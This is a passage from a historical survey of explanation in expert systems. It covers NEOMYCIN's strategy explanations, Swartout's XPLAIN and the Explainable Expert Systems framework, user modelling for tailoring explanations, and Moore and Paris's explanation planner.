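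NEOMYCIN's strategy consists of tasks and metarules. A task is a goal in the process of diagnosis, such as testing a hypothesis. A metarule is a way of pursuing a task. It has a condition, which the program checks against its medical knowledge and the history of the consultation, and an action, which may be to ask a question, apply a medical rule or start another task. For example, one metarule is to pursue unusual causes if there are any. When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up its "unusual causes" in the medical knowledge and finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*. By late 1983 the system had 30 tasks and 74 metarules, and none of them mentioned medicine.

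*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) showed how the program could explain this strategy. The sample patient is Mary, a 42-year-old with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN asks how severe the headache is, and the user types WHY. MYCIN would have answered with a medical rule. NEOMYCIN replies that it is trying to characterise the information it has just received and develop its list of possible diagnoses, and that severity is a characterising feature of headache. If the user types WHY again, it explains that it is trying to consider any new finding thoroughly, and that Mary's headache is a new finding. After a third WHY, it answers that it is gathering the chief complaint and major problems.

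To produce these answers, the program records each task it starts and each metarule that succeeds, along with the hypothesis or finding it was working on and the metarule that started the task. Each metarule has a general English translation with blanks, which the program fills in from these records. It can instead leave the wording general, in which case the first answer would be only that the requested item is a characterising feature of the recent finding under consideration. Hasling and colleagues thought concrete answers suited a consultation, while abstract ones were useful for teaching a method that students could apply elsewhere.

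NEOMYCIN can give different explanations for the same task. It asks whether Mary has a fever because it is testing the hypothesis that she has an infection, which is strongly associated with fever. Ten questions later it asks about granulomas, a kind of tissue abnormality, because it is testing for tuberculosis and granulomas would make tuberculosis more likely. A student who asks WHY both times can see that the program is applying the same procedure to two diseases.

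Hasling and colleagues report, without giving details, that people in trials needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate explanations of strategy. The program also could not yet justify its metarules or explain their order. Some of that order was arbitrary, because the researchers had no theory about which relations between findings and diseases to check first. The metarules therefore still had a smaller version of MYCIN's problem with rule order.

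The work was also expensive. Clancey needed many hours with the original rule authors to unravel what each condition was for, since nobody had written it down. (Swartout's XPLAIN was meant to avoid this by recording the reasons automatically during the design.)

### Knowing when to break a rule

NEOMYCIN complicates the claim that explanations need information that a system does not use to act. MYCIN did not state its strategic and structural knowledge separately, but once the researchers wrote that knowledge down, they could use it to run NEOMYCIN. Without its metarules, NEOMYCIN could not run a consultation, and without the label "unusual causes", the metarule that looks for that label would find nothing. Clancey thought that strategy and structure could be taken out of the rules and stated directly, whereas support knowledge would have to be somewhat redundant with the rules it supports.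 Support knowledge is therefore the clearest case of information used only for explanation. Clancey also looked at several programs outside medicine, including DENDRAL, which interpreted chemical data, and MOLGEN, which planned genetics experiments, and none of them represented support knowledge.

Even support knowledge can affect what a good physician does. A physician who knows that the rule against giving tetracycline to young children exists to protect their teeth may decide to break it when a child has an infection that could be fatal. A physician who knows only the rule has no basis for deciding. Clancey's other example is an outbreak of meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus that people ordinarily caught in California's San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds carried the organisms to the San Francisco Bay Area and infected people who had not been to the Valley. Someone who understood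 how the disease spread could have worked out the cause, but MYCIN could not have diagnosed these cases from its rules.

Adding the missing reasons to MYCIN as text would not have helped in either case, because the program could not reason with them. It would have needed a way to weigh stained teeth against a patient's life, or to work out where the wind might carry an organism. So MYCIN did not need support knowledge for ordinary cases, but a better program might have used it.

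Physicians often use rules without knowing the causal argument for them. When the researchers asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often couldn't. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting conscious steps. Clancey concluded that an expert may have an incomplete causal model behind a rule, or may never have learned one. A correct causal argument for a rule may therefore not be how anyone arrived at the rule, and a program that presents the argument is not necessarily reporting an expert's reasoning.

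Clancey considered whether MYCIN should have reasoned through the causal steps behind its rules, and decided that it should not. A physician often cannot observe how an organism entered the body, and infers it from the diagnosis instead. A student who tried to reason through the whole causal process in every ordinary case would be slow. Experts do use causal arguments when something is odd, or to check that a diagnosis makes sense. For example, if a bacterium that normally lives in the mouth turns up in the heart, they ask whether the patient has been to the dentist recently.

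### Justifications as design rationales

Ten years later, Clancey still thought the division into strategy, structure and support was valid. He regretted calling the strategy "domain-independent" and preferred "domain-general", because the original term had led some people to belittle the idea of separating medical knowledge from the procedure that uses it. He had also become less enthusiastic about making everything explicit. For example, NEOMYCIN had a metarule for asking general questions before specific ones. One could replace it with the exact conditions for doing so, such as that the physician is in a hurry and the finding is rare. But the program would then need information about both conditions, and it might fail to apply the principle where it would have been useful.

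His view of justifications had changed more. In the early 1980s he had treated a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. In 1993 he called it a design rationale, an argument that people make for a rule based on how they have used it. People can make many such arguments for and against the same rule, and the arguments change with the circumstances. A good one should describe what was wrong with the previous version.

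An early feature of MYCIN had a similar purpose. *Additional Knowledge Structures* describes a "Justification" slot, in which authors could comment on why they had thought a rule necessary, along with records of who wrote or edited the rule and when. The paragraph about burns in Rule 578 is a different sort of justification. It explains why burned patients get *Pseudomonas* infections, but not what had gone wrong, if anything, before the rule existed.

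The tetracycline rule shows why both might matter. Clancey's analysis of the early 1980s gives the age limit as 8, but his 1993 recollection of the rule as it stood in 1975 gives it as 7. Perhaps he misremembered, or someone changed the rule. The argument about bones and teeth fits both numbers equally well, so only a record of any change to the rule could show which happened.

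## Recording why the program was written as it was: XPLAIN and Explainable Expert Systems, 1981 to 1991

Clancey spent many hours with MYCIN's rule authors, working out why they had written their rules as they had. At MIT, Swartout wanted a program's reasons recorded from the start. In *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) argued that a program that explains itself by translating its code can tell users what it does, but can justify it only with text that someone wrote in advance. This is because, Swartout observed, a programmer needs the justifying knowledge to write the program but does not have to put it in the code.

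The old Digitalis Advisor, for example, checked the patient's calcium. If serum calcium was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, the program set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. Otherwise it set the factor to 1.00. The programmer knew that calcium mattered because high calcium and digitalis can push the heart towards the same dangerous rhythm, but the program needed only the threshold and the two factors.

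The programmer could have attached a sentence about heart rhythm to the check, but the sentence might stop matching the code after a revision. Swartout (1983) adds in *XPLAIN* that someone would have to anticipate every question a user might ask, which is nearly impossible for a large system. He also objects that the program could not interpret the sentence's meaning, so it could not use the sentence to draw an analogy or give a less detailed explanation.

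### One program, many possible reasons

Swartout saw two obstacles to building a cleverer explanation facility that could work out the reasons from the finished code, though he found the idea enticing because it would work for any program, including those whose programmers never thought about explanation. First, the facility would need roughly as much knowledge of medicine and treatment methods as it takes to write the program. Second, it would have to reason in the harder direction. Writing a program from facts and methods is deductive, whereas working back to them from the program is inductive, and the result may be ambiguous.

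The same ambiguity arises whenever two different sets of reasons would lead a programmer to write exactly the same code. Nothing in the code can show which set the programmer had in mind. Running the program doesn't help, because the code and the patient's data together determine every step in the trace, whichever reasons the programmer had.

Myxedema, the thyroid condition for which the old Digitalis Advisor used a factor of 0.67, shows how this can happen. One programmer might lower the dose because myxedema makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis, and another because it slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so that the drug builds up in the body. Both could write the same line of code. The difference matters because a program that already allows for slow removal would count myxedema twice if it also treated the condition as a sensitivity.

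The old program labeled myxedema a sensitivity, but the label is not reliable evidence for the first reason. Like a comment, it had no effect on the dose, and Swartout later found that it was wrong. A knowledgeable reader can often guess the reason for a piece of code, and may well be right, but this is still a guess about the programmer. A system meant to report the actual reasons needs another source for them.

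### Facts and methods

Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the program and record how it did so. He had originally intended to describe the program's development by hand, because he feared that automatic programming was too hard. But he came to think that most of the difficulty was in representing the knowledge, and that a system with enough knowledge to understand and explain a program would need little more to write it.

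XPLAIN's automatic programmer, called the Writer, drew on two separate bodies of knowledge. The first was the domain model, a network of medical facts in which arrows showed what causes what. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is not much smaller than a poisonous one. Too much increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. That can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Low potassium and high calcium also increase automaticity. Clancey called causal facts of this kind support knowledge.

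The domain model marked fibrillation as dangerous but contained nothing about how to prevent it. Swartout compared the model's knowledge to what students learn in the first two years of medical school, when they are taught facts in class. In the next two years they learn procedures by watching experienced physicians. XPLAIN's equivalent of these procedures was the second body of knowledge, a set of domain principles, which are general methods for tasks such as prescribing a drug.

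The principle for anticipating toxicity had three parts. The table shows each part in its general form and after the Writer applied it to potassium.

| Part | General form | Applied to potassium |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Anticipate the toxicity of a drug | Anticipate digitalis toxicity |
| Domain rationale | Some finding causes a dangerous change, and more of the drug causes the same change | Low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and so does more digitalis |
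| Prototype method | If the finding exists, reduce the dose; otherwise keep it the same | If potassium is low, reduce the dose of digitalis; otherwise keep it the same |

The general form is the common-sense idea that a physician should give less of a drug to a patient with another problem that makes the drug more dangerous. It mentions neither digitalis nor potassium. Swartout thought most of his principles for digitalis sensitivities would work for any drug, given a different domain model.

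### How the Writer produced a dose check

The Writer began with the goal of administering digitalis and divided it into smaller goals, such as anticipating toxicity. It then searched for a principle with a matching goal. If several matched, it used the most specific, so a developer could add special cases without changing the general method.

Next, the Writer searched the domain model for everything that fitted the domain rationale. In Swartout's simplified example, it found high calcium and low potassium. It ruled out the raised level of digitalis itself. It also ruled out any finding it had already matched, since a finding might cause several dangerous changes and one was enough. Finally, it required the finding's effect to add to that of digitalis at the point where the two causal chains met.

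The Writer made a copy of the prototype method for each match. Each copy contained new goals, such as finding out whether calcium was high and reducing the dose. The Writer refined these in the same way until it reached built-in operations, such as multiplying two numbers or setting a variable.

The Writer still had to decide whether the program should reduce the dose once or twice for a patient with both high calcium and low potassium. It treated this as another goal, and the principle it used allowed two reductions only if two conditions were met. Neither finding could be a cause of the other, because the program would then reduce the dose twice for one underlying problem. The effects of the two findings also had to add up, so that having both was worse than having one. The Writer found in the domain model that both conditions were met, so it placed the checks for calcium and potassium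 one after the other.

The same principle restricted how the program could reduce the dose. If each check subtracted a fixed amount, several checks might make the dose negative. The Writer therefore searched for a method that multiplied the dose by a positive number below one, which keeps it above zero. In one of Swartout's examples, the patient's calcium is 13, the threshold in the new program is 11, and the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20.

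The Writer saved a refinement structure, a tree with "administer digitalis" at the top, all the intermediate goals below it, and the program's basic operations at the bottom. The Writer also saved the facts that had matched each domain rationale. Unlike a trace, which covers a single consultation, the refinement structure records how the Writer derived the program, so it is the same for every patient.

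### Reading the reason back

If the user typed "why?" when the old Digitalis Advisor asked for a patient's calcium level, the program only listed its current goals, the last of which was to check sensitivity due to calcium. A physician could have guessed most of this from the request for the calcium level.

XPLAIN answered the same kind of question in four steps. Suppose that the program has asked for the patient's potassium level.

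1. It goes up the list of procedures that are currently running until it finds one suitable for a physician.
2. It states the purpose of the procedure above that one, which is to anticipate digitalis toxicity.
3. It finds the domain rationale that the Writer used at this point, along with the facts that matched it, and translates them into English.
4. It describes the current step, which is to reduce the dose if potassium is low.

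The third step gives the justification that low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and that more digitalis also increases automaticity. If the user then responds to the question about calcium by typing "why?", XPLAIN leaves out what it has already explained and points out the similarity to potassium.

XPLAIN could also describe a method in more general terms. The old program described how it checked sensitivities by listing six checks, such as "I check sensitivity due to calcium", and a final calculation. The list left out what the program would do about a sensitivity and what the six checks had in common. XPLAIN could instead translate the domain principle to explain that the program reduces the dose for each finding that causes a dangerous change also caused by digitalis, and that these findings are high calcium, low potassium and damage to the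 heart muscle. No procedure in the finished program stated this general idea, which Swartout said had been "compiled out" of the code.

The refinement process also let developers hide the list-keeping that had cluttered the old explanations. A developer could attach a viewpoint to any step in a prototype method, for example marking it as of interest only to programmers. Every check that the Writer made from that method inherited the mark, whereas in a hand-written program someone would have had to mark each check separately. When XPLAIN asked about a rhythm disturbance that strongly suggests digitalis poisoning, a physician who typed "why?" learned about that connection. Without this filtering, the answer was that the program would set a variable to 1 if the disturbance was present and to 0 if it was absent, which is useful to hardly anyone except someone maintaining the program. Deciding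 which viewpoint suited a particular user remained an open problem.

Swartout attributed the better explanations mainly to the refinement structure, because the part of XPLAIN that produced English was deliberately simple. He judged them better by comparing examples from the two programs, rather than by testing them with physicians.

### Reasons that the Writer had to use

The deletion test shows that XPLAIN's refinement structure is explanation-only information. If someone deletes it after the Writer has finished, the program recommends the same doses but can no longer justify them. But if someone deletes the arrow from low potassium to automaticity and runs the Writer again, the new program has no potassium check. The Writer needs the causal facts to produce the program, even though the finished program does not use them when it recommends doses.

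This does much to resolve the conflict between fidelity and justification. XPLAIN composed its explanations from what the Writer had used as well as what the running program used, so it could give reasons that had shaped the program.

It also makes some wrong reasons easier to notice. When Swartout tried to fit myxedema into the new system, he realised that its effect did not add to those of the other sensitivities as the principles required. He then learned from the medical literature that myxedema was not a sensitivity and belonged instead in the part of the program that calculated how quickly the body removes digitalis. He reached a similar conclusion about advanced age. The old program had treated both as sensitivities, and its explanations had repeated the mistake.

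This would not expose every wrong reason, because a wrong reason can still produce acceptable code. Suppose a developer had drawn an arrow from myxedema to increased automaticity and marked its effect as additive. The Writer would have produced a check that lowered the dose, which is sensible for such a patient, but XPLAIN would have given a false reason for it.

The record was also incomplete. The arrows in the domain model had no numerical weights, so XPLAIN prompted the developer when the program needed a number. XPLAIN could therefore explain why the program reduced the dose, but not why it multiplied the dose by 0.8 rather than 0.7. Domain principles had no justifications of their own, so a user who asked why the program lowered the dose instead of first correcting the patient's potassium would get no answer. Swartout had set aside the problem of choosing between different ways of writing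 a program, so the Writer had no rejected alternatives to report.

XPLAIN also could not explain its criteria for combining two reductions. Swartout had considered these to be of interest to programmers, but he acknowledged that this was not entirely right, since whether two conditions make each other worse is clearly a medical question.

### Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout moved to the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where he worked with Neches, Moore and later Paris on the Explainable Expert Systems (EES) framework, a set of tools for building many kinds of expert systems. According to Swartout and colleagues, EES was part of the US Defense Department's Strategic Computing Initiative.

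In the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris describes three flaws in ordinary expert systems. Their rules mix facts, problem-solving methods and terminology. They have no design record, because general knowledge is combined into specific rules "unrecorded, in the system builder's mind". And they present explanations only crudely, a problem the project tackled with a separate explanation planner.

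XPLAIN had already separated facts from methods and recorded how the Writer combined them. EES mainly added a better treatment of meaning. In XPLAIN, the domain rationale for anticipating toxicity effectively defined "sensitivity", but the system did not identify it as the word's definition. Swartout warned that XPLAIN would have trouble if one rationale redefined several terms at once. XPLAIN also did not deal with confusion about the program's own wording, such as "stable" kidney function.

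EES stored definitions explicitly in a hierarchy of concepts. Developers wrote its problem-solving methods, called plans, in terms of the same concepts. When no plan matched a goal, the program writer could therefore use the goal's definition to restate it. Paris calls this reformulation, and the program writer recorded every instance.

Her main example is the Program Enhancement Advisor, or PEA, which Neches and colleagues had described in 1985. PEA suggested ways to improve the style of Lisp programs. One was to replace `setq` with `setf`. Both store a value, but `setq` can only store it in a simple variable, while `setf` can also store it in other places, such as one part of a list. A conventional expert system would have contained a rule for making this replacement, but not the reason for it.

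The program writer derived that rule from PEA's knowledge base, which defined a maintainability-enhancing transformation as one in which the replacement has a more general use than the original.

| Current goal | How the program writer reached the next goal |
|---|---|
| Enhance the program's maintainability | A general plan for improving any characteristic is to apply transformations that enhance it |
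| Apply transformations that enhance maintainability | No plan matches, so it divides the goal into two that together cover it: local transformations, which involve one expression, and distributed ones, which involve several places in the program |
| Apply local transformations that enhance maintainability | No plan matches, so it replaces the phrase "enhance maintainability" with its definition |
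| Apply local transformations whose replacement has a more general use | No plan matches the whole set, so it makes a separate goal for each transformation in the set |
| Apply the `setq`-to-`setf` transformation | A plan matches, and it generates the instruction to replace `setq` with `setf` |

The design record contained this whole sequence, including which definitions the program writer had consulted. When a user in Paris's sample dialogue asks why PEA recommends `setf`, PEA answers that it is applying transformations that enhance maintainability and that this is one of them. When the user asks why again, PEA gives the definition and explains the difference between the two instructions. The user can then ask what a generalised variable is, and PEA answers from the same store of definitions.

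Paris says some readers may disagree that `setf` makes a program easier to maintain. She thinks the reason matters especially to them, because it shows why PEA made the recommendation. A programmer who sees the definition could well reply that a more general instruction is sometimes harder to read.

### Using the same record for maintenance

The EES researchers argued that the information needed for good explanations also makes an expert system easier to change. In a conventional system, one fact may affect many rules. To change it, a maintainer has to find all of those rules and check that they still work correctly with the others. In EES, the maintainer changes the fact, definition or plan where it is stored, and the program writer derives the expert system again.

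XPLAIN already worked this way. The old program had also checked for hypoxemia, a low level of oxygen in the blood, which the new version left out. Swartout expected that a check like this would be easy to add by drawing the appropriate causal arrows. The Writer would then produce the check, decide whether to combine it with the existing ones, and save the reasons for it, so nobody would have to update the explanations separately. XPLAIN also used much of the same causal model to anticipate digitalis poisoning before a patient took the drug and to look for signs of it afterwards.

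Explanations also help with maintenance. Paris points out that they let people check a system's knowledge and reasoning in a language they understand, and see the effects of a change.

Another group built a program that used recorded reasons itself. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) describes a system called the LAS, which recorded the beliefs that supported each of its other beliefs. When a belief turned out to be wrong, the LAS used this record and a classification of possible errors to narrow down which supporting beliefs might be at fault. It could then concentrate on those in a dialogue with a specialist. The paper contrasts this with XPLAIN, which used justifications to produce explanations for people. A program can therefore use the information that justifies a belief to repair its own knowledge as well as to produce explanations.

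The maintenance argument is convincing as engineering. Paris supports it with the framework's design and worked examples, but it would be stronger with a comparison of how long people took to make the same changes to an EES system and to an ordinary one. Deriving a program again also has risks. A new fact might match a principle that the maintainer had forgotten and so change the program in an unexpected place, though the design record would at least show how that had happened.

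### What it cost

Someone has to supply all this knowledge in a form that the program writer can use. Swartout wrote that a major part of the effort went into working out how to represent the domain principles and the domain model, and that having the Writer use them was then relatively easy.

Even so, XPLAIN reproduced only parts of the Digitalis Advisor. To finish it, Swartout would have needed routines for judging whether the patient was improving, principles for adjusting the dose in response, and the model of how the body removes digitalis. He expected this to take a fair amount of programming but to raise no major conceptual difficulties. EES was a more general framework, but Paris lists only demonstration-size systems that the project built with it. Besides PEA, the team worked with the computer company DEC to build a prototype for diagnosing faults in computer networks, and with Cedars-Sinai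 Hospital in Los Angeles to build one for assisting cardiologists in intensive care. None of these systems shows that the approach would have been practical for a system with as many rules as MYCIN.

The method also depended on automatic programming. XPLAIN let developers write parts of a program by hand when generating them was not feasible, and it could translate those parts into English. But the Writer had not derived them, so it had no record of their reasons. The explanations would be weakest where the knowledge was hardest to formalise, which is probably where users would often want a justification.

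Swartout answered the objection about effort by saying that there was unlikely to be an easier way. He conjectured that a system needs most of the knowledge required to write a program if its explanations are to come from an understanding of that program. One successful system is not much evidence for this. The conjecture also doesn't apply to prepared text, and a developer who is satisfied with a few paragraphs of it can write them in an afternoon. Paris called capturing the complete design rationale "a daunting task" and wrote that EES concentrated on the parts that matter for explanations.

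Michael Wick and William Thompson, who favoured building explanations separately from the problem solver, objected that justifications of this kind were better suited to knowledge engineers, the people who build expert systems, than to end users. The record, after all, describes how a program was written.

Some of the examples support them. PEA's first answer about `setf` is nearly circular. PEA says it recommends the change because it is making changes that enhance maintainability, and this is such a change. The answer accurately describes one part of the design record, but the user has to ask again to learn anything about Lisp. XPLAIN's overview of how it assesses digitalis poisoning describes separate assessments of highly specific, moderately specific and non-specific signs, and then their combination. A physician might want to know this, but it reads like a description of a program.

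The potassium answer, by contrast, is about the heart, and a physician could check it against a textbook. With XPLAIN's viewpoints, Swartout was also trying to separate what physicians wanted from what programmers wanted. The objection therefore seems right about explanations drawn from the parts of the record that describe the program's organisation, but not about those drawn from the parts that contain medical facts. Only trials with end users could show how often each kind satisfied them.

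Paris does not respond to this objection directly. Her closest response is to claim that EES's explanations are guaranteed to be accurate and to reflect any changes to the system, because EES always generates them from its underlying knowledge. If accuracy means agreement with the system, this is an advantage over separately written text. But it does not guarantee that the knowledge is true, and an accurate explanation may still be of little use to the person who asked for it.

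Swartout noticed that good teachers sometimes tell what he called white lies, simplified accounts that are strictly wrong but prepare a student for the correct one. XPLAIN could leave out details but could not deliberately simplify in this way. He suggested that it might do so by keeping old versions of a program. An earlier Digitalis Advisor reduced the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, while a later one varied the reduction according to how low the potassium was. An explanation could begin with the threshold, which is easier to understand, and then describe the variable reduction. The old versions could also help explain to a returning physician why the program now reduced the dose much less than before for a patient with slightly low potassium.

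## Fitting the explanation to the listener and the question, 1981 to 1998

XPLAIN could justify its dose checks, but it adapted its explanations only to broad classes of user, such as physicians and programmers. Physicians also differ in how much detail they need. A heart specialist may find an explanation of how calcium affects the heartbeat tedious, while a student may need every step. From the early 1980s, researchers gave their systems knowledge about the listener, and later about what an explanation was supposed to achieve, but hardly any of this knowledge affected the advice the systems gave.

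### Rating concepts for difficulty

Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, described a prototype that reasoned backwards from a goal, as MYCIN did, but with causal rules. Whoever added a concept to the system also rated its complexity and importance with numbers. Complexity measured how much a person had to know to follow the concept. Importance marked key ideas that an explanation should include even if their complexity was wrong for the user.

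Their main example is how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones. The glands raise the level of cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule, which stimulates the cells that break down bone. This releases calcium into the blood, more of it reaches the urine, and stones form.

Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program sets an upper limit two points above that rating and mentions the concepts whose complexity falls within the range. If the user asks for more detail, the program raises the limit by another two points. It always mentions both ends of the chain, and it closes any gaps by linking the remaining concepts directly. The table shows which of the main steps each of three explanations included.

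| Step in the chain | Expertise 3 (range 3 to 5) | Expertise 3, more detail (3 to 7) | Expertise 6 (6 to 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More cyclic AMP | No | No | No |
| More active bone-dissolving cells | No | No | Yes |
| Bone breakdown | No | Yes | Yes |
| High blood calcium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More calcium in the urine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kidney stones | Yes | Yes | Yes |

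High blood calcium has a complexity of 3, so the user with an expertise of 6 would not normally see it. It appears because its importance is 8, and the program includes any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's expertise.

Rules had complexity values as well, because a difficult mechanism can connect two simple concepts. In that case the program added a short prepared text about the mechanism. It also explained inferences from effects to causes differently. For example, bilirubin compounds in the fluid around a fetus suggest that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The program described how this breakdown leads to bilirubin in the fluid, then listed other possible causes, such as the mother's blood entering the fluid after an injury, so the user could see why the inference was uncertain.

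In Wallis and Shortliffe's account, the program bases its conclusions on its rules and their certainty factors, and uses the complexity and importance values only to choose what to mention. Deleting those values should therefore leave every diagnosis unchanged, which means they serve only to explain. The paper does not say so outright or report trying it.

The prototype also lacked an English interface, relied on the system builder to supply all the ratings, and used one number to represent everything a user knew. So a cardiologist who typed 8 would get an expert's explanation of kidney stones as well. Wallis and Shortliffe suggested rating users separately in different areas and correcting the ratings during the conversation, but they concentrated on the simpler version.

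### Working out what the user knows

A user model is a set of explicit assumptions about a user, such as what he or she knows, wants and prefers. Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, argued that a system needs individual models if its users differ in their knowledge or goals. If the users are all alike, the designer can build the assumptions into the program.

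Information about what a user knows is hard to get. Writing user models by hand might take longer than building the expert system's knowledge base. Asking users what they know is slow, and people often misjudge their own knowledge. So Kass and Finin built GUMAC, a program that inferred what a user knew from what the user said during a consultation. They developed its rules from transcripts of a radio programme on which callers asked for financial advice.

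The rules assume that the user is trying to cooperate:

- A user who mentions a $10,000 Treasury bill at 7½% interest probably knows what a Treasury bill and an interest rate are.
- A user who is asked for his yearly income and volunteers his wife's salary probably knows that a spouse's salary counts towards it.
- A user who leaves out something relevant may not know that it matters, although he may also think that the program can manage without it.

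Kass and Finin illustrate this with two investors in the same financial position. Both have $10,000 in a savings account, and the program would advise both to buy growth stocks for the same reasons. The first investor lists his investments in detail and volunteers his wife's income. The second says only that he earns $35,000, so the program has to ask whether he is married, whether his wife works and how much she earns.

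The explanation for the first investor can therefore skip how the program worked out his need for income and start with the choice of stocks. It introduces the unfamiliar term "debt securities" through examples he has shown he knows. The explanation for the second investor begins with his loans and income, and defines financial obligations as things he will need to pay for.

When an investor mentions his Treasury bill, he gives the program information about his finances, which it needs to give advice. He also shows that he knows the term "Treasury bill", which makes no difference to which investment suits him but affects how the program should explain its choice.

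Kass and Finin translated the investors' sentences into a formal language by hand and had not built the part of the program that would generate explanations, so the two explanations are examples of what such a program could produce. They also acknowledged there was no objective way to tell which of two explanations was better.

A system can know its user and still not know what the user is asking. Kass and Finin took from philosophers the idea that a why-question implicitly compares what happened with alternatives. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. A system that records only the rules it applied has no alternatives to compare with what happened.

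### The user's task

What people want to know also depends on what they are doing. Johnson and Johnson (1992), in *Explanation Facilities and Interactive Systems*, argued that the purpose of an explanation determines what it should contain and how a system should present it. They observed experts helping novices with tasks. Most of the explanations gave information such as facts, the meanings of terms or instructions. Only 17% described causal mechanisms, and fewer than 10% drew contrasts.

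Experts gave facts first, instructions later, and causes and justifications mainly at the end of a task. Johnson and Johnson predicted that this order would repeat within each part of a longer task. To test this, they divided a data analysis into stages, such as identifying the hypotheses and choosing a statistical test, and had an expert explain the work to people doing it. They had not analysed the results when they published the paper.

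The share of causal explanations was low, even though so much work on expert systems was about supplying missing causes. This doesn't show that the work was misguided, because a novice in the middle of a task needs to know what to do next, whereas a physician who has just received surprising advice needs a reason to accept it. A system that supports both would need a model of the task, including where each stage begins and ends, to determine when to offer each kind of explanation.

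### Nine requirements

Moore and Paris based their list of requirements on studies of how people explain things and on their experience building systems with EES. The list begins with fidelity and the use of several knowledge sources. The other seven requirements concern how the facility presents an explanation, responds to the user and develops over time.

| Aim | Requirements | What the facility needs |
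|---|---|---|
| Accurate and sufficient content | Fidelity; knowledge from multiple sources | The system's definitions, facts, problem-solving methods and record of execution |
| Coherent explanations, with alternatives | Naturalness; flexibility | Discourse strategies, which are patterns that people follow when they explain things, with several for each kind of question |
| A conversation with a particular person | Responsiveness; sensitivity | A dialogue history and a user model |
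| Use with new questions, fields and users | Extensibility; portability; adaptive capabilities | Strategies that developers can add to, and a way to learn from experience with users |

An expert system can solve problems with only part of the knowledge in the first row. Moore and Paris claimed to have achieved responsiveness and some kinds of sensitivity, but their paper does not describe a mechanism for learning new strategies.

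### Planning an explanation

Until then, purpose had mostly been something that designers kept in mind. Moore and Paris wrote a planner in which the purpose was an item of data, called a discourse goal. It described the effect that an explanation should have on the user, such as knowing a concept or deciding to make a change. The planner worked as follows:

1. It searches a library for strategies that could achieve the goal.
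2. It checks each strategy's constraints against the expert system's knowledge, the user model and the dialogue history. To explain a concept by analogy, for example, it needs a similar concept that the user knows or that has come up in the conversation.
3. If several strategies remain, it chooses between them by considering the user, the conversation so far and whether a strategy requires assumptions about what the user believes. According to *Deriving Procedural and Warning Instructions from Device and Environment Models*, it also takes into account how specific each strategy is.
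4. The chosen strategy may create subgoals, which the planner treats in the same way until it reaches speech acts, such as informing the user of a fact or recommending an action.
5. It saves the completed text plan in the dialogue history and passes it to another program, which writes the English.

Moore and Paris illustrate this with PEA, which advised Lisp programmers to replace `setq` with `setf`. The EES design record contained the reason for the advice, and the planner had to turn that reason into an explanation that would persuade the particular user to make the change.

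| What PEA tells the user | From knowledge about Lisp | From knowledge about explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Replace `(setq x 1)` with `(setf x 1)` | The recommended change | To get someone to do something, recommend it and then persuade them |
| `setq` can assign a value only to a simple variable, but `setf` can assign one to any generalised variable | What each instruction can do, and which difference matters for maintainability | To persuade someone to replace one thing with another, contrast the two in terms of a goal the user shares |
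| A generalised variable is a storage location that any access function can name | The definition | If the user model shows that a term is new to the user, say what kind of thing it is and what distinguishes it |

The knowledge base contained many differences between `setq` and `setf`, but the planner included only the one relevant to maintainability. It would not have needed to define "generalised variable" for a user who already knew the term. PEA did not need the strategies or the user model to decide to recommend `setf`. But the explanation's content came from the expert system's own knowledge, so the planner could adapt an explanation without making up a reason.

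The printed explanation never mentions maintainability. The planner treated it as a goal the user already shared, so a user who didn't make the connection could reasonably wonder why it matters that `setf` is more general. The answer is in the stored text plan, which records the purpose of each sentence and how it relates to the others.

This record let the system answer questions about its explanation, as MYCIN's history tree had let it answer questions about the consultation. In *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, Moore and Swartout (1989) used the recorded goals, strategies and assumptions to interpret ambiguous follow-up questions and to elaborate on explanations that a user had misunderstood. The plan also listed the other strategies the planner could have chosen. The user model became less critical because the system could respond to follow-up questions and so recover from a wrong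 assumption about the user.

Alison Cawsey's EDGE also planned explanations during a dialogue and modelled what the user knew. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) compares it with Moore and Paris's system. EDGE followed a longer teaching plan and asked questions to check what the user understood, which seemed less suitable for giving advice. Moore and Paris's system represented the effects of its statements on the user's mental state, which helped it recover from misunderstandings.

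Moore and Paris knew that planning an explanation piece by piece could leave it less well organised. Other researchers preferred to plan and revise the whole text before showing it to the user, but this took more work before there was any feedback. Moore and Paris thought experiments were needed to find out when each approach was better.

### Knowing how to talk about a field

A general strategy such as "identify the object, then describe its parts" does not specify which facts identify an object. In *Domain Communication Knowledge* (1990), Rambow called this missing information domain communication knowledge. People need it to communicate about a field, but not to reason about it.

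His clearest example is the question "What is a ship?", which a user could ask an earlier system called TEXT. The database recorded that a ship is a water-going vehicle and that it travels on the surface. A general strategy could have TEXT begin by identifying the ship, but neither the strategy nor the database specified that it should use these two facts to do so. TEXT's programmer had put that knowledge into its code.

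Rambow made such knowledge explicit in Joyce, a program that wrote descriptions of secure software designs. For each component of a design, the underlying system stored its name, security level and connections, and the size and position of its icon on the screen. All of these facts were true, and the icon's position could in principle identify a component. Joyce's instructions specified which facts to use and in what order.

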